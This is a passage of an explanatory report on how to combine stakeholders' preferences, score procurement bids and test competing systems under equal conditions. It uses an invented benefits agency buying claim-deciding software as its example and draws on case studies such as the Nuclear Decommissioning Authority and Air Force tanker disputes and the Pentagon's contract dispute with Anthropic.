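| Highest lowest score (maximin) | B | The level of a score | Gains to everyone else count for nothing |
| Nash product | C, if every group's fallback is 0 | Nothing, but each group needs a fallback | Rewards a group that can afford to refuse |
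| Majority vote | C | Nothing | Ignores how much people care |
| At least 50 points for each group | B | What counts as acceptable | May reject every option |

The finance office has the lowest score under C. Maximin would choose B instead, which gives the office 15 more points but takes 20 from the caseworkers and 37 from the claimants. People usually defend maximin for the sake of the vulnerable, but here it would protect the budget at the expense of people on benefits.

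Adding 15 points to all of the finance office's scores also changes the maximin choice from B to C, while C still has the highest average. To use maximin, we therefore need to know whether a finance score of 40 is worse than a claimant score of 53, which is at least as hard to establish as the size of a point.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies each group's gain over what it would get if the groups failed to agree:

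$$N(a) = \prod_k \left(U_k(a) - d_k\right)$$

$U_k(a)$ is group $k$'s score for option $a$, and $d_k$ is its score for the fallback. With every fallback at 0, B gets 55 × 60 × 53.3 = 176,000 and C gets 40 × 80 × 90 = 288,000. Doubling one group's scores, fallback included, doubles both products, so the groups' units don't have to match. This is an advantage, but the result now depends heavily on the fallback scores. If the finance office valued buying nothing at more than 28 points while the others still valued it at 0, B would win. The rule makes sense for bargaining between parties who can walk away. It is less suitable for claimants, who can't take their claims to another agency.

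Voting avoids all these comparisons, but someone must decide who the voters are. One vote per group gives thousands of claimants the same weight as one finance office, while one vote per person lets the claimants decide everything. Votes can also be weighted by how much people care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, for a choice between two options, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake produces the highest total utility. With these weights, a vote between B and C would give the finance office 15 votes, the caseworkers 20 and the claimants 37. C would win, as it does under a sum, but weighted voting needs the same comparable points as a sum.

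Setting a minimum for each group works well if the level is right. A minimum above 40 and up to 53 leaves only B, a lower one also lets C through, and a higher one rules out every option. A group that understands this has a reason to exaggerate its needs. The finance office, for example, can rule out C by insisting on 41 points.

### Keeping the rankings separate

Some methods don't merge the groups' preferences. The best known is Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis (MAMCA), which Cathy Macharis developed for transport planning. *Collaborative decision making in sustainable mobility* explains that each group has its own criteria, weights and way of expressing preferences, and the analyst compares the groups' views only at the end. According to te Boveldt (2023), in *Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis*, this produces a ranking for each stakeholder that can serve as a basis for negotiation.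 Earlier versions merged more of the preferences. CEESE, a research centre in Brussels, describes a 2004 version in which the analyst puts every group's objectives into one table and derives a ranking from it.

Schär's *Evaluation of Energy Scenarios* illustrates the method with a German village of 1,000 people that wants to generate its own electricity. The options are the current plan and three combinations of biomass, wind and solar power. The four hypothetical stakeholder groups are three age groups of residents and a group of experts. Biomass with wind comes first for three of the four. Wind with solar does very badly among residents aged 30 to 50, with a net score of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. They are the only group that considers the appearance of the landscape, and this option scores 1 out of 10 for it. An average would have made the option look mediocre, whereas the separate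 results for each group and criterion show planners what they would have to change. Schär made up the landscape scores for illustration, so the example isn't evidence about villagers.

The benefits agency could use its separate rankings in the same way. The finance office objects to C only because of its price. If C cost 3.5 million a year, the office would like it as much as B on the same scales, and below about 3.3 million all three groups would put C first. If the rules allow bargaining, a discount would settle the dispute better than any formula. If the supplier refuses, somebody still has to choose. Huang acknowledges in *Robust Stakeholder-Based Group-Decision Making Framework* that groups sometimes struggle to reach a consensus after seeing their separate results.

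Munda (2002), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, ranks the options but shows the conflict between groups in a separate analysis. Munda argues that giving weights to criteria amounts to giving weights to groups in society. He therefore rejects averaging weights from a survey and proposes deriving them from a few clear ethical positions. The agency might compare a ranking that weights all criteria equally with one that puts harm to claimants first.

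Munda's weights express importance, which would be a mistake in a weighted sum. But he combines them with rules that don't let a big advantage on one criterion offset a big disadvantage on another, so the weights work more like votes. Some of these rules also include a veto. Suppose cost has 60% of the votes, but no system may beat another if it wrongly denies at least five more claims per 1,000. System A beats B because it is cheaper, and B beats C for the same reason. But A can't beat C, because it wrongly denies six more claims per 1,000 than C does. The veto protects claimants even though their main criterion has few votes, but it leaves the agency without a complete ranking, which in Arrow's terms means giving up social ordering.

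Munda's case studies show why a separate analysis of conflict can be useful. In Troina, a Sicilian town of 10,000 people, researchers compared ways to manage the water supply. Carrying on as before came near the bottom on the criteria but ranked in the middle or higher for almost all the powerful groups, which helps explain why nobody had changed anything. In a study of a proposed ski resort expansion in the Catalan Pyrenees, some local people wouldn't say what they thought in focus groups because they feared for their jobs or their place in the community, so the team also needed anonymous questionnaires and private interviews. Caseworkers might be equally wary of criticising software that their managers want to buy.

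### Do different preferences lead to different choices?

This effort matters only if people with different preferences want different options. Two field studies that asked real stakeholders got quite different results.

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, studied how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could get its energy without carbon emissions by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy experts and a climate group, about what mattered to them. They turned the answers into 11 measures, such as running costs, land use and exposure to changing energy prices. A computer model found the cheapest energy system, then searched for very different systems that cost up to 30% more. This produced 691 options.

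In a second round, 12 people gave their preferences, two of them jointly, which made 11 stakeholders. The team used swing weighting and bisection, and also presented hypothetical options to find out whether people would let good results make up for bad ones. The stakeholders largely rejected what a weighted sum implied. The team therefore used a formula with an adjustable parameter, $\gamma$:

$$V = \left(\sum_j w_j \, v_j^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

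When $\gamma$ is 1, this is the weighted sum, and as $\gamma$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean. The team set it to 0.2, which allows little compensation.

A change like this can matter as much as a difference in weights. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the finance office and the caseworkers at the benefits agency would both put B first and only the claimants would still choose C, so the majority would shift from C to B. The agency shouldn't act on this result, because the zeros on its original scales are arbitrary, but it needs to ask each group how much compensation it accepts.

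At Bochum, no option was in every stakeholder's top 10%. The cheapest option ranked between 50th and 200th for each stakeholder and was in the top 10% for only three. People with similar rankings often came from different parts of the university, so their official roles would have been a poor guide to their preferences.

The stakeholders agreed more about the parts of the system. Every option in any stakeholder's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. They disagreed mostly about how to supply the remaining heat. One stakeholder cared a lot about investment costs and favoured biomethane boilers, while two others worried about energy prices and avoided electric heat pumps. The university could therefore start with the geothermal plant and the data centre while it decides on the rest.

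The stakeholders probably disagreed less than the lack of a shared favourite suggests. Bergup and colleagues found that several options had similarly high scores for each stakeholder, so an option could fall outside someone's top 10% and still score nearly as high as their favourite. The model also left out technical reliability, which several stakeholders considered important.

Scholten, Maurer and Lienert (2017) found much less disagreement in *Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment to support long-term water supply*, a study of four small Swiss municipalities with 24,200 inhabitants. Ten stakeholders considered 13 water supply options, from a central network to deliveries by lorry, under four possible futures up to 2050. The team used 30 measures to cover 44 objectives.

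The stakeholders gave these objectives considerably different weights, but their rankings differed little. In a simple model that used their weights and assumed conditions would stay much the same, a central system run by one cooperative ranked first for eight of the ten stakeholders, with unlimited water imports for five and limited imports for three. A central system run by an agency of the municipalities ranked first for the other two. In a future with rapid growth, the cooperative with unlimited imports ranked first for eight. The current system ranked below several alternatives for everyone. Even models that gave all objectives equal weight, instead of using the stakeholders' weights, identified the same group of best options.

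Scholten and colleagues explain that the best options all included regular replacement of old pipes. This improved what every stakeholder cared about, such as a reliable supply, and most stakeholders gave cost a fairly low weight. But all ten stakeholders were officials or water professionals. Ordinary households, who pay the bills, might have cared more about cost. The study also wasn't part of a real decision, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

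The Swiss study also tested the minimum levels below which some stakeholders had said they would reject an option. Applied as stated, these minimums ruled out every option but one. Even the current system failed, although nobody had called it unsatisfactory, because an expert had estimated that its water might fall short of hygiene standards on up to five days a year. The team had asked for the minimums before it had these estimates, so it couldn't point out the contradiction. When it relaxed the minimums enough for the current system to pass, the same three options ranked highest as before. The benefits agency should therefore find out how many claims its caseworkers currently deny wrongly before it asks anyone for the maximum they would accept.

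The options explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Swiss list included a few options that did well on nearly everything people cared about, so the weights hardly mattered. At Bochum, the options came from a computer search for systems that differed from one another at similar cost, so small differences in preferences could change the order. The agency's three systems are more like Bochum's, because any gain in accuracy costs money. What each group would give up is more informative than whether the groups share a favourite. If the agency buys C, the finance office loses 20 points compared with its first choice, and the other groups lose nothing. If the agency buys B, the finance office loses 5 points, the caseworkers 20 and the claimants 37.

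## How procurement scoring rules choose a winner

The benefits agency is a public body, so it has to say how it will choose a winner before it reads the bids, and then follow that method. A private buyer can decide what it wants after reading them. Most tenders combine pass-or-fail requirements, weighted marks for quality and a formula that turns prices into marks. A bid that passes every requirement gets a score equal to the weighted sum of its marks. The finance office's score is also a weighted sum, but here the bidders can see the weights and plan their bids around them.

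A bid that fails a requirement is rejected, however cheap it is. Some buyers build this rule into the score. *A Model for Choosing the Right ERP System* (Dasso and Funes, 2013) does so with Logic Scoring of Preference, which gives a whole group of features zero if an essential one is missing.

### Price formulas

The agency would still have to choose a price formula even if it published the finance office's weights (60% for cost, 30% for accuracy and 10% for wrongful denials) and fixed the two quality scales in advance.

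| Price formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the lowest bid (100) to the highest (0) | 60 | 55 | 40 | A |
| Lowest price divided by the bidder's price, times 100 | 60 | 65 | 70 | C |
| 50 for the average price, and one mark more or less for each 1% below or above it | 50 | 55 | 50 | B |
| Straight line from 1 million (100) to 6 million (0) | 48 | 61 | 64 | C |

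Any of the three systems can win, depending on the scoring formula, although the bids and the published weights are the same in every row. *A comparative study of formulas for choosing the economically most advantageous tender* (Stilger, Siderius and van Raaij, 2017) compared 38 such formulas and likewise found that the choice of formula "critically affects which bid wins".

The second row shows why. C costs twice as much as A, so its price score is 50 instead of the 0 it got under the straight line. The gap between the cheapest and the most expensive bid is therefore worth 30 points of the total instead of 60. In practice, cost now counts as much as accuracy, and the finance office would have to raise the published weight on cost above two thirds for A to rank first again.

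The formula is also curved, which puts bids in the middle at a disadvantage. A bidder loses 20 points by going from 2 million to 3 million, but only 10 by going from 3 million to 4 million. The law firm BTO Solicitors gives an example with bids of £10, £15 and £20, which are in the same proportions as the agency's. When price carries 25 marks, the middle bid gets 16.6, although halfway between the other two scores would be 18.75. At the agency, the curve puts B behind C. If price scores had fallen in a straight line from 100 to 50, B and C would have tied at 70.

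Unlike the first formula, dividing the lowest price by each bidder's price prevents a very expensive bid like System D from changing the other bidders' price scores, but a new lowest bid changes them all. Suppose the agency raises the weight on cost to 62%, keeps accuracy at three times the weight of wrongful denials, and receives bids only from B and C. B wins by 85.8 to 84.5. If A then bids, C beats B by 69 to 65, and A comes last with 62. Bowsher (2015), in *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation*, finds it strange that such common systems "so often operate unpredictably". Local Government Lawyer's *Goldilocks and the three problems* adds that the buyer has no control over these outlying bids. A bid of zero would leave every other bidder with no price marks.

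Formulas that compare bids with one another became standard. Shakespeare Martineau's *Evaluating price in tenders* reports that British authorities "invariably" used them under the 2015 regulations.

The fixed scale in the last row avoids this problem, because no bidder's score depends on another's. It still puts C first, because the finance office chose its weights for a range of 2 million, not 5 million. Setting the cost weight to about 79% restores the office's original trade-offs, and A wins again.

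*Price-quality ratios in value-for-money awards* proposes dividing each bid's quality points by its price instead of scoring price separately. All bidders start with the same number of quality points and compete for the rest. The more points they start with, the more price matters. If the agency's bidders all start with 60 points and compete for the other 40, A gets 30 points per million, B 28 and C 25, so A wins. If they start with none, A scores zero and C wins.

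The most direct method is to give quality a monetary value. The finance office was willing to pay about 167,000 a year for each point of accuracy and 56,000 for each wrongful denial avoided per 1,000 cases. Subtracting the value of each system's improvements over A from its price gives adjusted prices of 2 million for A, 2.17 million for B and 2.67 million for C, so A wins. Every bidder can calculate its own adjusted price, and other bids can't affect it. The drawback is political: the agency would have to publish what it will pay to avoid wrongly refusing somebody's benefits. The other formulas also imply such a figure, but the agency may not know what it is until it opens the bids.

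### How bidders respond

Bidders design their offers to fit the rule. The economist Yeon-Koo Che worked out how in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), for rules that put quality in money. Let $s(q)$ be the published value of quality $q$, so that a bid scores $s(q) - p$, and let $c(q)$ be what that quality costs the supplier. A supplier that wants to reach a score of $t$ has to charge $p = s(q) - t$, which leaves a profit of

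$$s(q) - c(q) - t$$

Whatever $t$ is, the supplier does best by choosing the quality that maximises $s(q) - c(q)$. It can therefore settle its design without considering its rivals, and competition affects only the price. Because the agency values one more point of accuracy at 167,000, B's supplier should add the point if it would cost 100,000 a year but not if it would cost 200,000, which is also what the agency would want.

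In *Properties of Scoring Auctions* (2008), John Asker and Estelle Cantillon extended the theory to suppliers that differ in several ways, such as in their fixed costs and in how cheaply they can improve accuracy. For bidding purposes, these differences reduce to one number for each supplier, its highest possible $s(q) - c(q)$. They also showed that if the scoring rule reflects the buyer's real preferences, the buyer can expect to do better than by setting a minimum quality and taking the lowest price.

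Che found that the buyer can do better still by rewarding quality slightly less than it values it, because suppliers that are unusually good at providing quality can otherwise keep much of the benefit as profit. A buyer may therefore deliberately publish a rule that differs from its preferences. This works only if the buyer sticks to the rule after seeing the bids, when it will be tempted to choose a better system that scored lower under the rule.

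The argument fails if the agency scores price by dividing the lowest price by each bidder's price. One more point of accuracy adds 5 points to B's total. With A bidding 2 million, B's supplier could raise its price from 3 million to about 3.43 million before the higher price cancelled that gain. It would therefore gain by adding a point of accuracy that costs 400,000 a year, more than twice what the finance office thinks it is worth. If the lowest bid were 1 million, B's supplier could raise its price by 1 million. The right design therefore depends on a rival's price, which the supplier has to guess.

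Formulas that score each bid relative to the others also reward collusion. When scores fell in a straight line from the lowest bid to the highest, System D's hopeless offer moved C from last place to first. C's supplier would therefore have a reason to ask a friendly company to submit such an offer. Doing so is illegal, and a fixed scale would also remove the incentive.

Good field evidence shows that bidders respond when a rule puts a price on quality. For some road contracts, California's transport department adds a published charge to each bid for every day the work will take. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari, 2011) compared these contracts with otherwise similar ones and found that contractors finished the work 30% to 40% faster. Officials chose which projects to treat this way, so some of the difference could reflect the projects themselves,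 though the difference is large. Days are also easier to measure than the accuracy of a system for deciding claims, which depends on which claims the buyer tests.

### What the law requires

Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, contracts go to the "most advantageous tender", a phrase that replaced "most economically advantageous tender". The buyer must publish its criteria, explain how it will assess bids against them, and say whether failing any of them disqualifies a bid. It must also indicate the criteria's relative importance, by weights, by ranking or in some other way. A losing bidder that sues within the standstill period, normally eight working days, automatically stops the buyer from signing the contract.

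The European Union's 2014 directive normally requires buyers to publish weights, which can be ranges, but lets them rank the criteria by importance if weights aren't possible. The price formula can stay private. In the *TNS Dimarso* case (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer need not publish its method of marking, provided that the method doesn't alter the published criteria or weights. This condition can be hard to meet. The agency's published weight on cost was 60% under all four formulas, but the difference in cost marks between the cheapest and most expensive bids ranged from 24 to 60.

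US federal law requires agencies to state in a solicitation which factors will decide the award and their relative importance. Agencies must also state whether all the factors other than price, combined, count for more than price, about the same or less. Numerical weights are optional, and many agencies use colours or adjectives instead. Without numbers, officials have more freedom to weigh differences that nobody predicted, but it is harder to tell whether they followed their own rules.

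### The nuclear clean-up contract

In 2014 Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority chose a consortium to clean up 12 old nuclear sites. The contract could last about 14 years, and the Authority expected to spend up to £4.2 billion in the first seven. The Cavendish Fluor Partnership won with a score of 86.48%, while the other bidder, a consortium of EnergySolutions and Bechtel, scored 85.42%.

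EnergySolutions sued. In *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, the judge, Fraser (2016), found two kinds of error, either of which would have changed the winner.

One problem was in the quality marks. The evaluators gave EnergySolutions' consortium a low mark on the Dungeness site because it hadn't listed two systems, an effluent treatment plant and a groundwater pump, as critical assets. The winner hadn't listed them either but lost no marks for it. The Authority admitted that it had given the losing bid a 1 on two requirements that deserved a 5, the top mark. After all the corrections, EnergySolutions' consortium scored 91.48% and the winner 85.56%.

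The other error was in scoring the pass-or-fail requirements. The winning bid should have failed two of them and been disqualified. The evaluators realised this, asked the team running the competition for guidance, and found a way to give the bid passing marks. Fraser called this "fudging", which he defined as "choosing an outcome, and manipulating the evaluation to reach that outcome". He also wondered why the Authority had imposed such strict terms if it was so reluctant to apply them.

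The Authority probably never held the preferences it published. It had told bidders that no amount of quality elsewhere could make up for failing these requirements, but when a strong bid failed, its own staff didn't believe that. The Swiss water study had the same problem with minimum levels that ruled out nearly every option, but its researchers could relax them. A public buyer can't do that after the bids arrive without being unfair to everyone who followed the rules. It should first test each requirement on imaginary bids, asking whether it would really reject an excellent bid that failed the requirement.

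EnergySolutions had spent about £10 million on its bid and claimed around £100 million in damages. It hadn't sued in time to stop the contract, so the Authority might have to pay those damages as well as paying the winner for the work. In 2017 the Authority settled with EnergySolutions and Bechtel for nearly £100 million. The National Audit Office put the total cost at about £122 million, including legal fees and staff time. The Authority also ended the winner's contract nine years early, because the work was very different from what the tender had described. A few weeks after the settlement, the Supreme Court ruled in the same case that a losing bidder could get damages only for a sufficiently serious breach.

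### The tanker contract

In February 2008 the US Air Force chose Northrop Grumman over Boeing to supply tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Fairchild Air Force Base's *AF officials comment on GAO tanker bid decision* reports that the deal covered up to 179 aircraft for about $35 billion. Boeing protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, and won in June.

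The Air Force had published an order of importance instead of numerical weights. Key performance parameters came first, then key system attributes, then everything else. GAO's *The Boeing Company* (2008) explains that most of Boeing's major advantages in refuelling were in the top group, while most of Northrop Grumman's were in the bottom one. GAO found no evidence that the officials who made the choice had taken this into account. The Air Force had also asked bidders to meet as many of the optional requirements as possible, but it gave Boeing no credit for meeting far more of them than Northrop Grumman.

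The Air Force also misapplied a value function. It set a minimum for each key parameter and, for some, a higher objective. Under the published rules, bidders could earn credit for performance between the two but would get "no consideration" for exceeding the objective, so the value function was flat above that point. The Air Force nevertheless treated it as a key advantage that Northrop Grumman's aircraft exceeded the objective for fuel delivered at a given distance by more than Boeing's did.

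Northrop Grumman had also refused to commit to a required two-year deadline for helping the Air Force set up its own maintenance. The Air Force raised this several times, then excused the refusal as an "administrative oversight". GAO considered the deadline a requirement that the bid had failed to meet. The Air Force also told Boeing that it had fully met one objective, then changed its mind without telling Boeing, which therefore had no chance to improve its offer.

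The costs were very close.

| Estimated lifetime cost | Boeing | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| At the award | $108.044 billion | $108.010 billion |
| After the Air Force corrected its errors | $108.041 billion | $108.133 billion |

The corrections came to about $126 million, nearly four times the original gap, and reversed the order of the two bids. All concerned the cost of new buildings and runways at air bases. GAO found further faults in these estimates, caused by survey teams visiting the bases before the bids arrived. At one base, the team planned storage for 75 seats per aircraft, although both proposed tankers carried more.

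The reversal matters little, because a difference of less than 0.1% in a 25-year forecast is no reason to prefer either aircraft, and the rules made cost less important than capability. The failure to apply the published order of importance was more serious. Even so, we can't conclude that Boeing should have won. GAO rejected many of Boeing's complaints and accepted the Air Force's view that Northrop Grumman's aircraft was better at carrying cargo and passengers. Gordon (2008), in *Air Force Procurement*, told Congress that GAO took no view on which tanker was better, and that Boeing hadn't alleged bias.

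GAO recommended reopening talks with both companies and making a new decision. The Pentagon instead cancelled the competition and started another in 2010 with a very different rule. Bidders had to meet 372 requirements, and the lowest adjusted price would win. Another 93 features were optional and would count only if the prices were within 1% of each other. Northrop Grumman withdrew, complaining that these terms favoured Boeing's smaller aircraft. Its European partner, EADS, bid without it, and Boeing won in February 2011, three years after the first award.

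The second rule was much easier to apply and defend, and it shows how far a rule can decide the winner before anyone bids. A larger aircraft's extra capacity had counted in its favor under the first competition's rules, at least as the Air Force applied them, but under the second it counted for almost nothing unless it lowered the adjusted price.

### Rules for buying AI

US agencies buying AI also follow memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It has no scoring formula. Its instructions are to favour American AI, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. Most of these instructions become contract terms that a supplier accepts or rejects.

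A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It presumes that a system with a major effect on people's access to government benefits is "high-impact", so the agency has to test it before use, assess its effects, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If the invented agency were American, it would have to make some of the claimants' concerns into requirements, even if the finance office gave them only 10% of the marks. The memorandum sets no limit on wrongful denials, so the agency would still have to choose between A's 8 per 1,000 and C's 2.

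Later rules added requirements. In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 required agencies to state in their contracts for large language models that the models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. These terms are much harder to test than a two-year deadline, so two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets them. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department, the Department of Defense under a newer name, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The department was already arguing with one of its suppliers about such a term.

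### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two bans, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans.

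Each side had a pass-or-fail requirement that the other's offer failed. The Pentagon would not accept a contract that kept the two restrictions, and Anthropic would not accept one that removed them. This left no mutually acceptable contracts for a weighted sum to choose between. A lower price would not have changed that, and quality was not the obstacle, since Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

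The two sides may have been closer on how to use Claude than on who should decide. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto. On this view, officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and a company shouldn't be able to overrule them through its terms of service. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is an operational risk, even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

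Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't cover, so a promise to stay within the law would be too weak. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both positions are reasonable for a party to a contract, and normally the Pentagon would have bought from someone else. Instead, when Anthropic refused the final demand, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for threats such as sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, barred other contractors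 from using it as a subcontractor. Failing a requirement shows that a product is wrong for one buyer, but the label needs evidence that the product is dangerous. Two courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon had that evidence.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic couldn't access it and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

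On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. It was reviewing a separate designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Unpredictability alone would count against every supplier of large language models, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends mainly on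 the lack of trust.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

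## Judging one subject under equal conditions

Every tender rule starts from figures such as system C's 96% accuracy, but nobody can measure that accuracy without giving C claims to decide, documents to read, a computer to run on and a time limit. Similarly, nobody can time a processor without memory, a disk, an operating system and programs to run. Changing any of these evaluation conditions may change the figure, so the agency can attribute C's lead to C itself only if A and B ran under equivalent conditions.

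### The layers of a test

Zhan and colleagues sort the conditions into five layers, each of which depends on the ones above it.

| Layer | Testing a processor | Testing the agency's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compile programs | Decide benefit claims |
| Instances | Particular source files | The 1,000 old claims |
| Method | The compiler's algorithms | One recommendation per claim |
| Implementation | A particular version of the compiler | The exact instructions and settings |
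| Support system | Memory, disk, operating system | Computers, case files, staff |

Conditions are equivalent if they match at every layer. A set of conditions, $C = E' \times E \times A' \times A \times S$, contains every combination of a task, an instance, a method, an implementation and a support system. Zhan and colleagues call two sets equivalent if a one-to-one matching exists between them. This formal definition is too weak, because such a matching exists between any 1,000 simple claims and any 1,000 hard ones. They add in prose that the matched parts must themselves be equivalent, which someone who knows about benefits would have to judge.

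Full equivalence is often impossible, and in that case Zhan and colleagues accept "least equivalent" conditions, in which only the task and the instances have to match. The agency would meet this minimum by sending all three suppliers the same claims and letting them use their own computers and settings. But if C won, the agency couldn't tell how much of its lead came from the supplier's computers.

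The evaluator separates such causes by building a "reference evaluation model", which changes one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. The number of runs grows quickly because the numbers of options multiply. Testing three systems on 1,000 claims with two sets of documents and three time limits takes 18,000 runs. Picking one baseline and varying each condition separately from there takes fewer runs, but it can miss cases where two variables interact. Suppose that the agency's figures for B and C come from tests in which the systems could read each claimant's case file, and that both do worse without it.

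| Documents available | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Application form only | 93% | 91% |
| Form and case file | 94% | 96% |

If B's supplier had tested with the file and C's supplier without it, B would have appeared to lead by 3 points. Each row of the table is a fair comparison, but the rows have different winners, and the rule that conditions must be equal doesn't determine which row to use. The agency should use the second row because its caseworkers have the file when they work.

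### One processor, many scores

Zhan and colleagues ran three suites of benchmark programs on the same Intel Xeon Gold 5120T processor, with the same memory, disk and operating system. Two of the suites came from SPEC, whose tests are the industry standard. Both include a program called gcc, which measures how long the processor takes to compile code.

| Version of gcc | Time | Score | How SPEC calculates the score |
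|---|---|---|---|
| CPU2006 | 373 seconds | 21.6 | Reference machine's time divided by this time |
| CPU2017, speed | 823 seconds | 4.8 | The same, with a newer reference machine |
| CPU2017, rate | 758 seconds | 105 | The same as for speed, times the number of copies running |

The highest score is 22 times the lowest, mostly because the scores are calculated differently. The two CPU2017 tests took similar times, but the rate score is much higher, mainly because it counts 56 copies. The 2006 version uses a much slower reference machine, an older compiler and different input. The third suite, PARSEC, has no reference machine and reports plain seconds, so a higher number is worse. The experiment shows that nobody can interpret a score without its formula. Zhan and colleagues would have needed to test at least two processors to find out whether the suites rank processors differently.

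Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation*, provide better evidence of how much test conditions affect a processor's results. SPEC recommends settings for the data, the compiler options and the number of copies or threads, but leaves other conditions open, including the compiler, operating system and memory. Wang and colleagues used their own tests and SPEC's published results to compare 16 such set-ups for one processor. Its results varied by as little as 4% on one program and as much as 231% on another. The overall scores for the four parts of the suite varied by 43% to 142%. A buyer comparing two published scores could easily conclude that one processor was better when the difference came from the memory.

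They then varied some of the settings that SPEC recommends, and gcc took anywhere from 1.1 to 1,197 seconds, partly because some runs had far more data or many more copies to process. For 23 of the 43 programs, the time under SPEC's recommended settings fell outside the 99% confidence interval for the average over all settings. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that SPEC's settings are unrepresentative doesn't follow from this, because the interval shows where the average probably lies, not where most individual results lie. With enough samples, the interval would become so narrow that the times for nearly every setting would fall outside it.

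Their comparison of two processors is more useful. Under SPEC's recommended settings, an x86 processor finished gcc 194 seconds sooner than an ARM processor. Over 32 settings that were the same for both, the x86 processor's average lead was only 24 seconds, with a 99% interval from −18 to 66, so there may be no real difference. The recommended settings gave the x86 processor 56 copies of gcc to run and the ARM processor 64, one for each hardware thread. The raw times don't account for the extra copies, though SPEC's rate score does.

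Medical researchers can't find two identical patients, so they assign treatments at random and rely on large numbers to even out the differences. An evaluator can test every processor under the same conditions. In a test with 720 known settings, Wang and colleagues needed 32 matched settings per processor for about 97% of their confidence intervals to contain the true difference. With random assignment, they needed about 250 per processor to do as well.

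### The best one, or one that is good enough

So far the agency has asked which system is best. It could also ask whether a particular system is good enough to use. *Basic Evaluation Concepts and Problem Statements* makes a related distinction between measuring "how much" and testing "whether". One of its examples is a cooling fan that must reach 3,000 revolutions per minute within a second of the temperature passing 50°C. An engineer can pass or fail that fan without comparing it with others.

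Jozo Dujmović, who developed Logic Scoring of Preference, argues that judging a single candidate is the basic case. People often have only one option, such as a job offer, and have to decide whether to accept it. When there are several candidates, even the best may deserve rejection. An evaluator who can score each candidate against the requirements can also find the best one by comparing the scores.

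PROMETHEE illustrates his concern because it works with differences between pairs. With the thresholds the agency set earlier, C's accuracy gets a preference of 0.25 over B's, and B's gets 0.75 over A's. If all three systems were 20 points less accurate, at 70%, 74% and 76%, these preferences would be the same. Scores on a scale that runs from the worst system on offer to the best would not change either. Neither method's results would show the agency that the software it was about to buy gets about a quarter of its cases wrong.

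The agency could fix this by adding its current process as a fourth option. If caseworkers without software get 92% of cases right, A is less accurate than they are, while B and C are more accurate. Pairwise methods can therefore handle acceptance, but only if someone supplies a standard from outside the bids. This supports Dujmović's main point, but he goes too far in treating acceptance as independent of comparison. A minimum standard is often a judgement about the alternatives. An unemployed worker with one offer, for example, will think about what other offers might turn up.

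Equal conditions also help less in deciding whether to accept a system than in ranking several. If the old claims are easier than new ones and inflate every system's accuracy by 5 points, the ranking is still right, but a system that appears to meet a required 90% is only 85% accurate on new claims.

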